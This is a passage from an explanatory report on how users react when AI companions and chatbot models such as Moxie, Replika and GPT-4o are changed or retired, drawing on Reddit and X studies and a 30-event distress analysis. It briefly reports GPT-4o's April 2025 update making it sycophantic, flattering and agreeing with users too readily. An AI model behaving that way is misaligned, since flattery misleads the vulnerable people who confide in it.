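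In *Rip Moxie* (2026), Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues analysed Embodied's public messages and users' online posts about the shutdown of its social robot, Moxie. They concluded that companies put much more care into helping people bond with a social robot than into helping them part with it. They found that the emotional, technical and communicative work of the shutdown fell to parents. Embodied sent parents a letter to help them explain the closure, but parents still had to talk to and comfort their child and decide what to do with the robot.

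According to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*, the OpenMoxie project lets Embodied's Moxie robot run without the company's servers, but only if the owner installed a particular update before the servers shut down and sets up a replacement server. Embodied does not support the project. Families who missed the update or couldn't manage the setup were left with a robot that no longer worked.

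In Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*, the chief executive said that some parents, hoping to avoid this, had proposed subscription fees "far above" anything the company had considered, and that others had suggested publishing the technology or buying the firm. Higher fees would do little for customers if the company had already run out of money.

For *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of distressed children saying goodbye to Moxie. Participants most often held the company responsible, but many also named parents, developers, marketers or the government. They were almost evenly split over whether the service should have to continue. The study doesn't show how many children suffered or for how long, because the researchers chose the clips for their distress and the participants didn't know the families.

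The ending can be gentler when the robot keeps working. For *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen went back in 2025 to 19 families who had taken in a reading robot for preschool children four years earlier. Eighteen still had it, though the children had outgrown it, and many kept it charged and on display. Because the robot still worked, each family could decide when, if ever, to part with it, whereas families with a Moxie had to be ready to lose it by a date that Embodied chose.

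### How people detect a change and fight it

Many people with AI partners use general-purpose chatbots rather than companion apps. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts from the Reddit community of the same name, which had more than 27,000 members. About 37% of the posts mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, while 1.6% mentioned one with Replika, a companion app. Posters who said how their relationship began more often described drifting into it, typically while using the chatbot for work or a creative project, than looking for one. People who start using a chatbot for such tasks are unlikely to ask how long the model will be available.

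About 17% of the discussion was about updates and loss. Long-term users notice changes in a companion much as they would in a friend, by comparing its tone, warmth and habits of speech with what they remember. Some could describe the differences between OpenAI's models in detail. Others noticed that the voice had changed in spoken conversations and felt it was a different person. A companion might also forget the relationship, or refuse something it used to do.

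More than a fifth of the discussion of updates was about a companion that seemed to change gradually while the model's name stayed the same. One user felt that their companion was a little different every time they came back after a break. They could have been right, since a model can change without its name changing. The differences could also have been chance, because a chatbot rarely answers the same way twice. Without the company's records, a user can't tell which.

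To hold on to a companion, people in the community save logs and PDFs of important conversations. While the companion still sounds right, they ask it to describe its style, then paste the description into ChatGPT's custom instructions whenever it begins to drift. They tell it when a reply sounds like "a default bot" and praise it when it gets the tone right. After an update, some retell the couple's history to the new model, and one advised treating this as a way to grow closer instead of as wasted effort. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which drew on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, found similar habits. When updates disrupted their companions, users rewrote the instructions or moved the companion to another service.

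Unlike the developers of Tenantline, who can bill their customers, a person who spends three weeks trying to restore a companion does the work unpaid. Some people also pay more to keep an old model. One member of the community had applied for a 13-hour shift to afford the subscription that would bring back a companion on GPT-4o.

### Why some people rebuild and others mourn

When a model is retired, some users can recreate their companion on a rival service within days, while others mourn it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tries to explain this difference using posts from five Reddit communities. The researchers had an AI model search 307,717 posts for descriptions of a relationship with an AI ending or being disrupted, including endings that users chose, and it identified 86,551. That total is probably much too high, because when two of the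 researchers checked 500 random posts by hand, only 10% qualified, which would make about 31,000. The explanation is based on about 800 posts that the researchers studied closely, in rounds, until new ones stopped adding anything.

The researchers found that many users think of the companion as separate from the technology that runs it. One said of a partner, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid", a companion app. For someone who thinks this way, the same companion can continue on a new model if the user copies over its character description, memories and old conversations, which some users call transferring its "essence". One person said they had partially "reincarnated" a companion on Google's Gemini.

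A small minority saw no separation between the companion and the model. One user with an AI "family" on GPT-4o reasoned that a newer model would have all the old memories but would not be the same beings, since each model is a different neural network. On that view, copying cannot preserve the companion, which dies when the model is retired.

People's reactions also depend on whom they blame. Those who think the company has interfered believe the companion is still there, trapped behind a safety filter, and they try to rescue it. Those who think the companion itself has changed tend to look back on the relationship and grieve, because they see nobody left to rescue.

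Hoping to reverse the change can prolong the pain. People who believed it was reversible often tried repeatedly to repair their companion, and one described feeding archived conversations to a chatbot, watching it "die" again and being unable to stop. The researchers compare this to what the psychologist Pauline Boss calls ambiguous loss, in which someone is neither clearly present nor clearly gone, so mourning can't properly begin. People who chose to end the relationship themselves seemed to move on more easily, even when it hurt. But they may also have been readier to leave, and the researchers studied single posts, so they couldn't check how either group was doing months later.

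Users disagree about whether a rebuilt companion can replace the old one, and the disagreement has a technical basis. A companion's behaviour comes partly from text, such as its instructions, saved memories and chat history, and partly from the model's weights. A user can often copy the text, but the company keeps the weights. A rebuilt companion therefore has the old one's memories and history but talks like a different model. That may satisfy someone who mostly valued the shared history, but not someone who loved the companion's exact phrasing.

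Rebuilding also takes time and a way to get the text out. *After the lights go out*, a study of posts on the Chinese platform Weibo about the shutdown of an AI agent, notes that users can save information and plan a move between the announcement and the closure. Soulmate's users had a chance to save their personas in the days before it closed. Sixth Tone reports that when the Chinese chatbot Doubao dropped its companion features in July 2026, it gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, while a rival removed its companion features immediately. A six-year-old with a Moxie robot can't rebuild anything without a parent who knows how to run a server.

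### Whether the posts exaggerate the harm

A sceptic could accept these findings and still doubt that updates do much damage. The posts come from people who care enough about an AI to join a forum about it. In the first Replika study, 3,784 people wrote the posts, equivalent to about 0.15% of the 2.5 million active users that De Freitas and colleagues give for the app. Attachment may also be unusual among people who use chatbots for company. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) cites a survey in the United States and Britain in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of using them that way. Under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI, and no age group had a higher rate.

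People also write "I can't cope" about minor frustrations, and De Freitas told Boles that the study captures only markers in language, not clinical assessments. Some users who were in real distress may have been distressed before the update. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research in which Replika users' posts had more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. The 18 companion users the researchers interviewed had often turned to an AI when they were lonely or grieving, or after a relationship broke down.

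The forums were already full of devoted and often lonely people on 2 February 2023, so devotion and loneliness alone can't explain why the posts turned so negative the next day. But the update may also have changed who was posting. The number of posts quadrupled, and some of the extra ones probably came from people who showed up only to complain. The experiments avoid that problem because they compared similar people who imagined different updates, and most participants in the first one had no paid subscription. However, they measured how people expected to feel, and people can be wrong about that, as the Facebook users who became slightly happier after a month away may have been.

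The low share of users who posted is also a weak argument, because counting posters can understate harm as easily as overstate it. The pattern does recur, though. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) mentions a comparison of 30 disruptions across several platforms, in which expressions of anxiety, stress and grief rose immediately after the disruptions.

If many of the people affected were already struggling, researchers should be more cautious about attributing their distress to an update. The update may still have done them considerable harm, since people with few friends have less support when a companion disappears. Replika advertised itself to such people as "The AI companion who cares".

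Whether people would be better off without a companion in the long run is a separate question. In the *My Boyfriend is AI* community, 25% of posts described a clear net benefit and 3% a net harm, while 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependency. The sample included only the most popular posts in a supportive forum. An AI model classified them, and a second model agreed with it only moderately, so the proportions are rough. De Freitas doesn't think attachment to an AI is a problem in itself, and says it can make people more resilient. He thinks the danger is that it leaves them vulnerable to harm from the company's later decisions.

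## What happened when GPT-4o was changed, removed and retired?

Replika's users had signed up for a companion, whereas most of GPT-4o's users encountered it by opening ChatGPT. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculated that only the original ChatGPT model was the default for longer. People used GPT-4o for many reasons, and some kept using it for its company.

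### A model that kept changing

OpenAI updated GPT-4o many times under the same name. In August 2024 it told users that it wanted to explain how the model's replies had changed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. In January 2025 OpenAI made the model use emojis a bit more, and in March it reported that early testers were seeing fewer.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI made what it called subtle changes to GPT-4o, meant to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Four days later OpenAI undid them because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. It could do so that quickly because it still had the earlier version.

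People who later asked for GPT-4o back were therefore asking for one of several versions, probably the one they remembered from 2025. That version is hard to get. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it would soon bring its latest improvements to a dated snapshot in the API, but Wu found in August 2026 that the newest snapshot was still the one from 20 November 2024. The API had also offered the version used in ChatGPT, as "chatgpt-4o-latest", but OpenAI removed it on 17 February 2026, four days after retiring GPT-4o from the app. People who have since turned to the API for GPT-4o have found an older version than the one they lost.

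### Removal and return in August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit almost at once. Some people had lost a way of working, or suspected that the new system was sending their questions to cheaper models. Others felt bereft. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one person said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On 10 August, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back. He said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake, and that ChatGPT would start showing which model was answering.

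GPT-4o returned as an option for paying users, while GPT-5 remained the default. Free users, who had used GPT-4o for more than a year, did not get it back. They are easy to overlook because the later argument was about subscribers, who could still lose access to it.

Some Anthropic users were attached to its models too. On 2 August 2025, about 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3, after Anthropic had shut off three models in that family with two months' notice. OpenAI gave no notice before removing GPT-4o, and its users protested. But this comparison can't show how much the notice helped, because ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time and people who go to a funeral for a chatbot are an unusual group.

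### Sensitive conversations sent to other models

After GPT-4o returned, users who selected it could still get answers from another model. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that a router would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that ChatGPT might switch models mid-chat when the subject was sensitive or emotional. From early October, OpenAI sent such conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a model without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o. ChatGPT would tell users which model was answering only if they asked.

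The router changed almost nothing for someone who used GPT-4o to plan meals, but someone who turned to it on bad nights could lose it at those moments while still paying for it and seeing its name in the menu. For that person, the withdrawal began in September 2025, months before the retirement, and OpenAI set no date for it and offered no way to opt out.

Remarks by OpenAI's staff made the mood worse. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff who posts as "roon" wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and they hoped it would die soon. They later deleted the post, but Wu notes that others had already copied it.

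### The retirement and the 0.1% figure

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini.

OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o in 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their work, especially creative work, and preferred the model's style and warmth. It said it had since used their feedback to improve the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to let users adjust settings such as warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention safety, though it was by then facing lawsuits over the deaths of people who had used ChatGPT.

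The first of these reasons did not hold for long. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, one of the two models it had offered as evidence of progress, on 11 March 2026, 26 days after it retired GPT-4o.

The 0.1% figure was probably accurate, but it is a poor measure of what people stood to lose. OpenAI didn't say how many people it represented. Of the 700 million weekly users in August 2025, 0.1% would be 700,000 people. The real number may have been lower, since fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than in a given week, or higher if the service had grown since then.

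OpenAI also didn't say whether "users" included people on the free plan, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If they were included and 5% of users were paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of the people who could choose it.

OpenAI also caused some of the decline. It had removed the model for free users, made another model the default for everyone else, and routed some of the most personal conversations to other models. People who had cancelled their subscriptions in August or September were no longer counted. The low share in January 2026 shows that few people still chose GPT-4o under those conditions, but not how many would have chosen it freely. Like any usage share, it also doesn't measure how much each person would miss the model.

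### What the protesters wrote

In August 2025 people began protesting on X under the hashtag #keep4o, with petitions, testimonials and appeals to Altman. Two studies have analysed those posts.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts from only 381 accounts, dated 6 to 14 August 2025, the days around GPT-4o's removal and return. Two researchers read every post and sorted the posts into ten categories, with close agreement. About 13% of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% described an attachment to it.

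Both shares look low partly because 59% of the posts fitted none of the ten categories. Among the 611 that fitted at least one, about a third expressed dependence for work and two thirds expressed attachment. Of the 192 posts about work, 93 also described a bond with the model. One person who used GPT-4o in a creative business called it their partner and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Listing workers and attached users as separate groups will therefore count some of these people twice or miss part of what they lost.

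Some of the posters, like a minority of the companion users in earlier studies, believed that the companion and the model were the same thing. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai suggests that this belief explains why so few people talked about moving to another service. If Rui exists only on GPT-4o, his user can't move him elsewhere and can only press OpenAI to reverse its decision.

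Lai also used lists of words and phrases to test whether people who felt deprived of a choice were more likely to protest in terms of rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice in any way, 27.7% used the language of rights, consent or fair process, compared with 14.9% of the other posts. The same posts were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief and friendship.

The result is weaker than it looks. When Lai grouped the posts by how strongly they described the loss, the 41 that plainly said a choice had been removed mentioned rights no more often (14.6%) than the rest. Nearly all of the difference came from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which (52%) used the language of rights. A few prolific writers could have produced many of those 31. The test also has a problem, because "you forced this on me" and "I have a right to choose" are nearly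 the same complaint. Lai kept the word lists separate so that no phrase counted twice, but people who use one phrase will tend to use the other. Lai treats the pattern as suggestive and says the study can't show causation.

Wu, an independent researcher, covered a much longer period and many more languages. The corpus contains 61,846 original posts under the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten each. Posting spiked in August 2025 and rose again at several later changes. The largest wave of protest came around the retirement in February 2026, even though it had been announced in advance.

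Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model. Each post could have up to two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column shows how well a human reader agreed with the majority labels from five AI models on a sample of the posts.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason | Agreement between human and AI labels (kappa) |
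|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% | 0.62 |
| The style and quality of its replies | 31% | 0.58 |
| Users' rights and the fairness of the decision | 29% | 0.59 |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% | 0.80 |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% | 0.73 |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11% | 0.52 |
| Other | 2% | 0.50 |

As in Lai's posts, the relationship comes ahead of practical help, and the two overlap. Of the posts about personalised help and shared work, 63% also mentioned trust or the relationship.

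Of the 27,560 posts in Wu's data that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% asked it to restore or keep GPT-4o. About 21% objected to changes in how the model behaved while it was still available, such as the routing. About 1% (311 posts) asked for compensation or another specific remedy. Perhaps few people thought they could get any, or perhaps money was not what they wanted.

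There is reason to be careful with these percentages, because Wu wrote the categories but had an AI model, GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, apply them to the whole corpus. The check on its work is still incomplete and covers only the reasons, in 200 posts. Five AI models and one person who had not helped write the categories labelled those posts. Kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Researchers usually call 0.4 to 0.6 moderate and 0.6 to 0.8 substantial, so the person's agreement with the models ranged from moderate to substantial.

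The models' labels agreed slightly better than that on most of the main reasons, but AI models can make the same mistakes. With labels this uncertain, the order of the top five reasons could change if people recoded the posts. The finding that no single reason dominated is more likely to hold. The figures for demands have not been tested this way yet.

Neither study can show how many ChatGPT users agreed with the protesters, because both counted posts under #keep4o and hardly anyone who preferred GPT-5 would have used that hashtag.

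### Whether the successors were colder

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, in which a person seeks support for problems such as grief, panic attacks or loneliness. The researchers ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini (a reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini (a small model in the GPT-5 family). An AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six measures.

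| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were tiny, and gaps at least that large would turn up by chance more than one time in ten. The newer models were better at noticing that someone was in danger, but more willing to give advice that the psychologist's scoring rules leave to professionals. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

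Some conversations had alarming moments that the averages don't show. In one, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes being in acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for detecting the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In another, a lonely retiree gradually comes to depend on the AI. GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's hardly changed. That retiree resembles some of the people who protested. GPT-4o was quite possibly both the model such people would miss most and a less safe one to confide in.

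Keeman and Keeman conclude that the protesters were wrong about what had changed. That goes further than their evidence. They tested GPT-5-mini through the API, whereas most subscribers who lost GPT-4o were comparing it with the larger GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in the app. The GPT-4o in the API may also have differed from the version people knew from ChatGPT. The researchers told all three models to be warm, which may have narrowed any difference in how they would otherwise have sounded. Every model had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for one to score higher than another. No human rated the replies, and the first author's company owns the scoring software.

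Clinical empathy, which includes recognising a person's feelings and reflecting them back, is also narrower than what people missed. They wrote about humour, phrasing and a familiar voice, and a model can acknowledge grief correctly in a tone the user dislikes. OpenAI said that subscribers had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and in January 2026 it was still promising to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" in its newer models. So the newer models did sound different, even if the study is right that they were no worse at recognising feelings.

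The researchers suggest that memory may explain the gap between the scores and the complaints. GPT-4o's replies varied more in quality than GPT-5-mini's, and people tend to remember the best moments of an experience better than the average ones. Users might have remembered a few unusually perceptive replies, while those in crisis might not have noticed when the model missed the signs. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on actual users. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied the most, though it had no comparable following. The researchers attribute its lack of a following to its being a developer model that few ordinary users talked to.

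### Later withdrawals

OpenAI's customers were also sorry to lose other models after GPT-4o. The company has handled these later cases more consistently and has stopped reversing its decisions.

| What OpenAI withdrew | Notice | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 7 August 2025 | None | Yes, for paying users, within days |
| Standard Voice, due 9 September 2025 | Announced in August | Yes, on 10 September |
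| GPT-4o, 13 February 2026 | 15 days | No |
| GPT-4.5, 26 June 2026 | 29 days | No |
| GPT-5.5, 14 October 2026 | About four weeks | No |
| Standard and Advanced Voice, due 11 December 2026 | 31 days | None reported |
| GPT-5.6, due 23 December 2026 | About four weeks | None reported |

OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 relatively quietly. Only paying users could still select the model, which was the last GPT-4 model open to ordinary users. OpenAI announced the retirement in its release notes on 28 May, and Android Authority's *ChatGPT is retiring this beloved legacy model in June* described the announcement as quiet. OpenAI had said it would retire the model on 27 June, but its *Legacy model access for Enterprise and Edu users* gives the date as 26 June. Existing conversations could continue with GPT-5.5.

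GPT-5.5 was in ChatGPT for less than six months. By 17 September, Jin (2026) had reported in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* that it would be retired. On 14 October it left the chat app, ChatGPT Work and Codex on every plan. The complaints in 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026) were more about work and money than companionship. GPT-5.5 was quick and economical, and newer models tend to use more tokens, the small chunks of text by which AI companies measure usage, so a forced move could raise the cost of the same job. OpenAI pointed users to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who chose GPT-5.6 Sol on 14 October has to move again by 23 December, ten weeks later.

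OpenAI's response changed most clearly over the voice modes. Standard Voice turns speech into text, has a text model write the answer and reads it aloud, which makes it slow. Advanced Voice handles the sound directly but waits for the speaker to finish. InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026) recalls that OpenAI planned to end Standard Voice in September 2025 but relented after protests, and that Turley acknowledged it was special to many people.

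On 10 November 2026 the company announced that it would end both modes in favour of GPT-Live, which can listen and talk at the same time. According to McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, OpenAI's reason was that nearly all voice users had already switched. This is much the same argument as the 0.1% figure, with the same weakness. TechRadar's *I'm beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me* describes the objectors as a small but very vocal group.

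The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks OpenAI to keep Standard Voice alongside GPT-Live, and says that customers depend on it for professional, educational and accessibility reasons. Someone who needs a slower exchange because of a disability may have few substitutes, so some losses could be serious even if few people object. OpenAI has promised to make GPT-Live's answers deeper over time, which suggests that some users will lose the old modes before the new one can match them.

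GPT-5.6 followed within two weeks. According to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026), users protested on X that they were losing their favourite model.

It is hard to say whether people minded these withdrawals less than the loss of GPT-4o. No one has yet studied the later protests as Lai and Wu studied #keep4o, and news reports can't show whether one protest was bigger than another. People may have grieved less because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 each lasted about half a year, while GPT-4o had been the default for more than a year, long enough for people to build habits and histories around it. A month's notice also gives people time to save what they can. But users may also have stopped protesting because they learned in February 2026 that it no longer worked.

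Extra time has gone mainly to organisations, some of which had seven more weeks with GPT-4o. Some corporate customers, including those working under the US government's FedRAMP security standard, will switch to GPT-Live later than everyone else. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements, lists similar exceptions for GPT-5.6. One version will remain available through a separate offering called Daybreak Blue, and another for workspaces whose AI processing is done in the United Arab Emirates. Individual subscribers can use GPT-5.6 in ordinary chats until 23 December.

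## What makes a change worse, and which users are hit hardest?

Luka changed Replika without warning, Soulmate's developer announced its closure, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o and then restored it for paying users. These cases differ in several ways, so comparing two of them can't show which difference mattered. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 cases.

### Thirty disruptions

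The researchers started with 79 Google Play apps that had at least a million downloads and could be used for companionship. They searched for news about each one with words such as "remove", "restrict" and "shut down", then searched separately for services that had already closed. They found 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Sixteen of the platforms were companion products, and the other three were the general assistants ChatGPT, Meta AI and Inflection's Pi.

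The list includes only changes that users visibly objected to or that cut off access completely. It therefore leaves out updates that nobody minded, and probably makes disruptions look more harmful than they usually are.

| What the company changed | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It withdrew a service, character or model | 11 | Soulmate closed |
| It limited how much people could chat, or how much history they kept | 7 | Chai, a companion app, tried showing only the last 14 days of chats |
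| It limited what people could say or do in a chat | 5 | ChatGPT sent sensitive conversations to other models |
| It put a new model behind the same character | 4 | Users of Character.AI found their characters repetitive after a model update |
| It closed one way of reaching the service | 2 | SpicyChat's iPhone app stopped working, but its website stayed open |
| It removed one feature | 1 | Replika dropped erotic role-play |

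Safety or legal compliance was a reason for 15 of the changes, commercial or organisational trouble for 11, and ordinary product development for five. (One event had two reasons.) Commercial trouble led only to withdrawals and limits on how much people could chat. The safety and legal category also includes pressure from other companies. For example, Character.AI removed some characters after copyright complaints, and Janitor AI lost access to a model because of its supplier's terms.

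The researchers then rated every event high or low on four features that might make it more harmful. They chose only features a company could check before making a change, so that the ratings wouldn't depend on how upset people became.

Relational discontinuity was rated high if a change removed or heavily restricted something people relied on to continue the relationship, which 22 of the 30 changes did. The removal of GPT-4o got a high rating, but the April 2025 update that made it sycophantic got a low one because people could still talk to the same model. All five limits on what people could say or do also got high ratings, although nobody lost access to the app.

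Population vulnerability was high in the nine events that directly affected a group such as children or people with a health condition. Communication deficit was high in the 20 events where the company didn't adequately explain beforehand what would change and when. Transition-support deficit was high in the 22 where the company offered no concrete help, such as data export, a refund, a farewell conversation or temporary access to the old version. An apology didn't count. Soulmate's developer gave about a week's notice but no such help, while Inflection gave Pi's users tools to export their conversations.

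### How the researchers measured the reaction

For 19 of the 30 events, the researchers could establish a starting date and find busy enough Reddit forums. They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after. Software labelled each post or comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and the researchers calculated the daily share with each label. They also used a list of words from grief forums to score how intense and how positive the language was.

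The software was right about 90% of the time in earlier tests, but it may be less accurate on posts written after a companion disappears. It classifies posts by their words and short phrases, so it might label someone as having suicidal thoughts just because they wrote that the company "killed" their companion.

To estimate the effect of each event, the researchers used an interrupted time-series model. It takes the pattern before an event, extends it forward, and measures how far the real figures depart from it. In simplified form, the main equation is:

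level on day t = baseline + trend × t + controls + D × (jump + bend × t)

t is the number of days since the disruption, so it is negative beforehand. The baseline is the usual level for that platform and event, and the trend is any rise or fall already under way. The controls are the same measurements from three Reddit forums, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, that the event shouldn't affect. They account for anything else that upset people across Reddit on the same day. D is 0 before the disruption and 1 from that day on, so the last two terms apply only from then. The jump is the immediate change on the day of the disruption, and the bend is how much the slope of the trend changes afterwards.

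The researchers fitted one model to all 19 events. Each event has its own jump, but the model assumes that the jumps cluster around an average that depends on the event's four ratings. The amount this average changes with each rating is the estimate of how much that factor matters. If an event has little data, the model pulls its estimated jump towards those of similar events.

### How much distress rose

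Do and colleagues report changes in odds. If 1% of posts show suicidal thoughts, for example, the odds are 1 to 99. After an average disruption, the odds rose immediately by 10.1% for anxiety, 5.8% for stress and 11.5% for suicidal expression. Grief-related language also became more intense. The researchers found no clear average rise in depression or loneliness.

An 11.5% rise in odds is a small absolute change when the starting share is small. If 1% of posts were labeled as showing suicidal thoughts beforehand, the odds would rise from 0.0101 to 0.0113 and the share from 1% to about 1.11%. In a forum with 10,000 posts, that means 111 labeled posts instead of 100. The 1% is only an illustration, but the calculation is similar for any rare kind of post.

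The rise in suicidal expression is also uncertain. The model's 95% interval runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise, which includes zero. The researchers kept the result because they accepted a set of findings if no more than about 5% of them were likely to have the wrong sign. An increase is therefore more likely than a decrease, but its size is very uncertain. The intervals for anxiety and stress only just exclude zero.

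### What went with a stronger reaction

Reactions varied widely between events, and the averages don't show this. For each factor, the table gives the difference in reaction between events rated high and events rated low, with the other factors held constant.

| Factor | Difference in odds at the start | Difference over the next two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | Suicidal expression 46% higher, loneliness 35%, stress 12%, depression 10% | Anxiety, depression and stress fell faster |
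| No transition support | Loneliness 49% higher, depression 8% | Loneliness and depression fell faster |
| Poor communication | None retained | Depression grew by 1.4% a day |
| Vulnerable group | None retained | None retained |

The 46% is the gap between two kinds of event, not a 46% rise. If the 19 events had the same mix of ratings as the full 30, the model's figures imply that the odds of suicidal expression rose by about 23% when a change cut into the relationship and fell by about 15% when it didn't. On the 1% baseline, the shares would be about 1.23% and 0.85%. The gap could be anywhere from 10% to 91%.

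Where companies gave no practical help, the extra loneliness shrank by almost 4% a day, a rate that would eliminate it in about ten days. Suicidal expression did not clearly decline, but 14 days of data are too few to show that it lasted.

After changes that disrupted users' relationships with the AI, their grief-related language was more intense but also more positive. They may have been writing fondly about what they had lost, as some of Replika's users did.

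The case for transition support looks good but isn't proved. A company that builds an export tool may also treat its users better in other ways, and the data can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of that treatment. A rush of people who came only to complain may also have skewed the figures, as on the Replika forums. Still, export tools and a period of continued access are fairly cheap, so a company doesn't need certainty to justify them.

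### Whether advance notice helps

In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 26 people interact with an AI companion and then ended it, either suddenly or after a warning. Surprisingly, the warning made no clear difference on the day of the change.

People who were warned felt less loss, especially less sadness. If warnings did nothing, a difference that large would turn up by chance about once in 90 tries. The benefit was greater for people who had become more attached to the companion (1.55 standard deviations) than for the rest (0.81). A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average, and a difference of 0.8 is usually considered large. The researchers also found that the warning did no commercial harm in the short term.

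If the experiment's groups were equal, each had only 13 people, and dividing them by attachment leaves six or seven people in each subgroup, so the two figures for attachment are very rough. An experiment also can't reproduce a two-year relationship. But the warning was the main difference between the groups, whereas real companies that give notice usually differ from those that don't in many other ways.

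The Reddit analysis may have missed part of the effect of notice because its model gives each event only one starting date. If Soulmate's users began to grieve when they read the announcement, a week before the closure, the model would have counted some of that grief as part of the normal level. Do and colleagues did find that signs of depression grew by about 21% in total over the following fortnight where communication had been poor, though that estimate is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero. But it would make sense if people who don't know what has happened, or whether it is permanent, take longer to adjust.

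### Why vulnerable groups don't stand out

Do and colleagues found no extra effect for changes that directly affected vulnerable groups, but this is weak evidence that those groups cope as well as everyone else.

The first is the small number of events. If the 19 had the same mix as the full 30, only about six directly affected a vulnerable group. The model also had to estimate the effects of three other factors from the same 19 cases. Even the clearest finding, about suicidal expression, had a very wide range of uncertainty, so the analysis could easily miss a moderate effect.

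The rating method also makes any difference between the high and low groups harder to see. The researchers gave an event a high rating only if the vulnerability was evident before anyone reacted, as with a robot for children, because otherwise people's distress would count as both cause and effect. But this meant that the withdrawal of GPT-4o counted as an event for general users, even though some of them were ill or lonely, so the low group includes vulnerable people too.

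A rating of high or low also can't show degree. For example, OpenMoxie, which kept some Moxie robots working, counted as transition support even though some families couldn't use it. Some of the people at greatest risk also don't post on Reddit. Moxie was for children aged five to ten, so their distress would appear there only if a parent described it.

Do and colleagues say that vulnerable groups may need extra preparation and support. Finding out whether these groups are hit harder requires studying the people in them, and that evidence is patchier.

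### Children and teenagers

The largest known change affecting teenagers was at Character.AI, an app where people chat with AI characters. In October 2025, after a 14-year-old user's suicide and the legal pressure that followed, the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats by late November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. Do and colleagues cite research by Poonsiriwong and colleagues as evidence that some users found losing access highly distressing.

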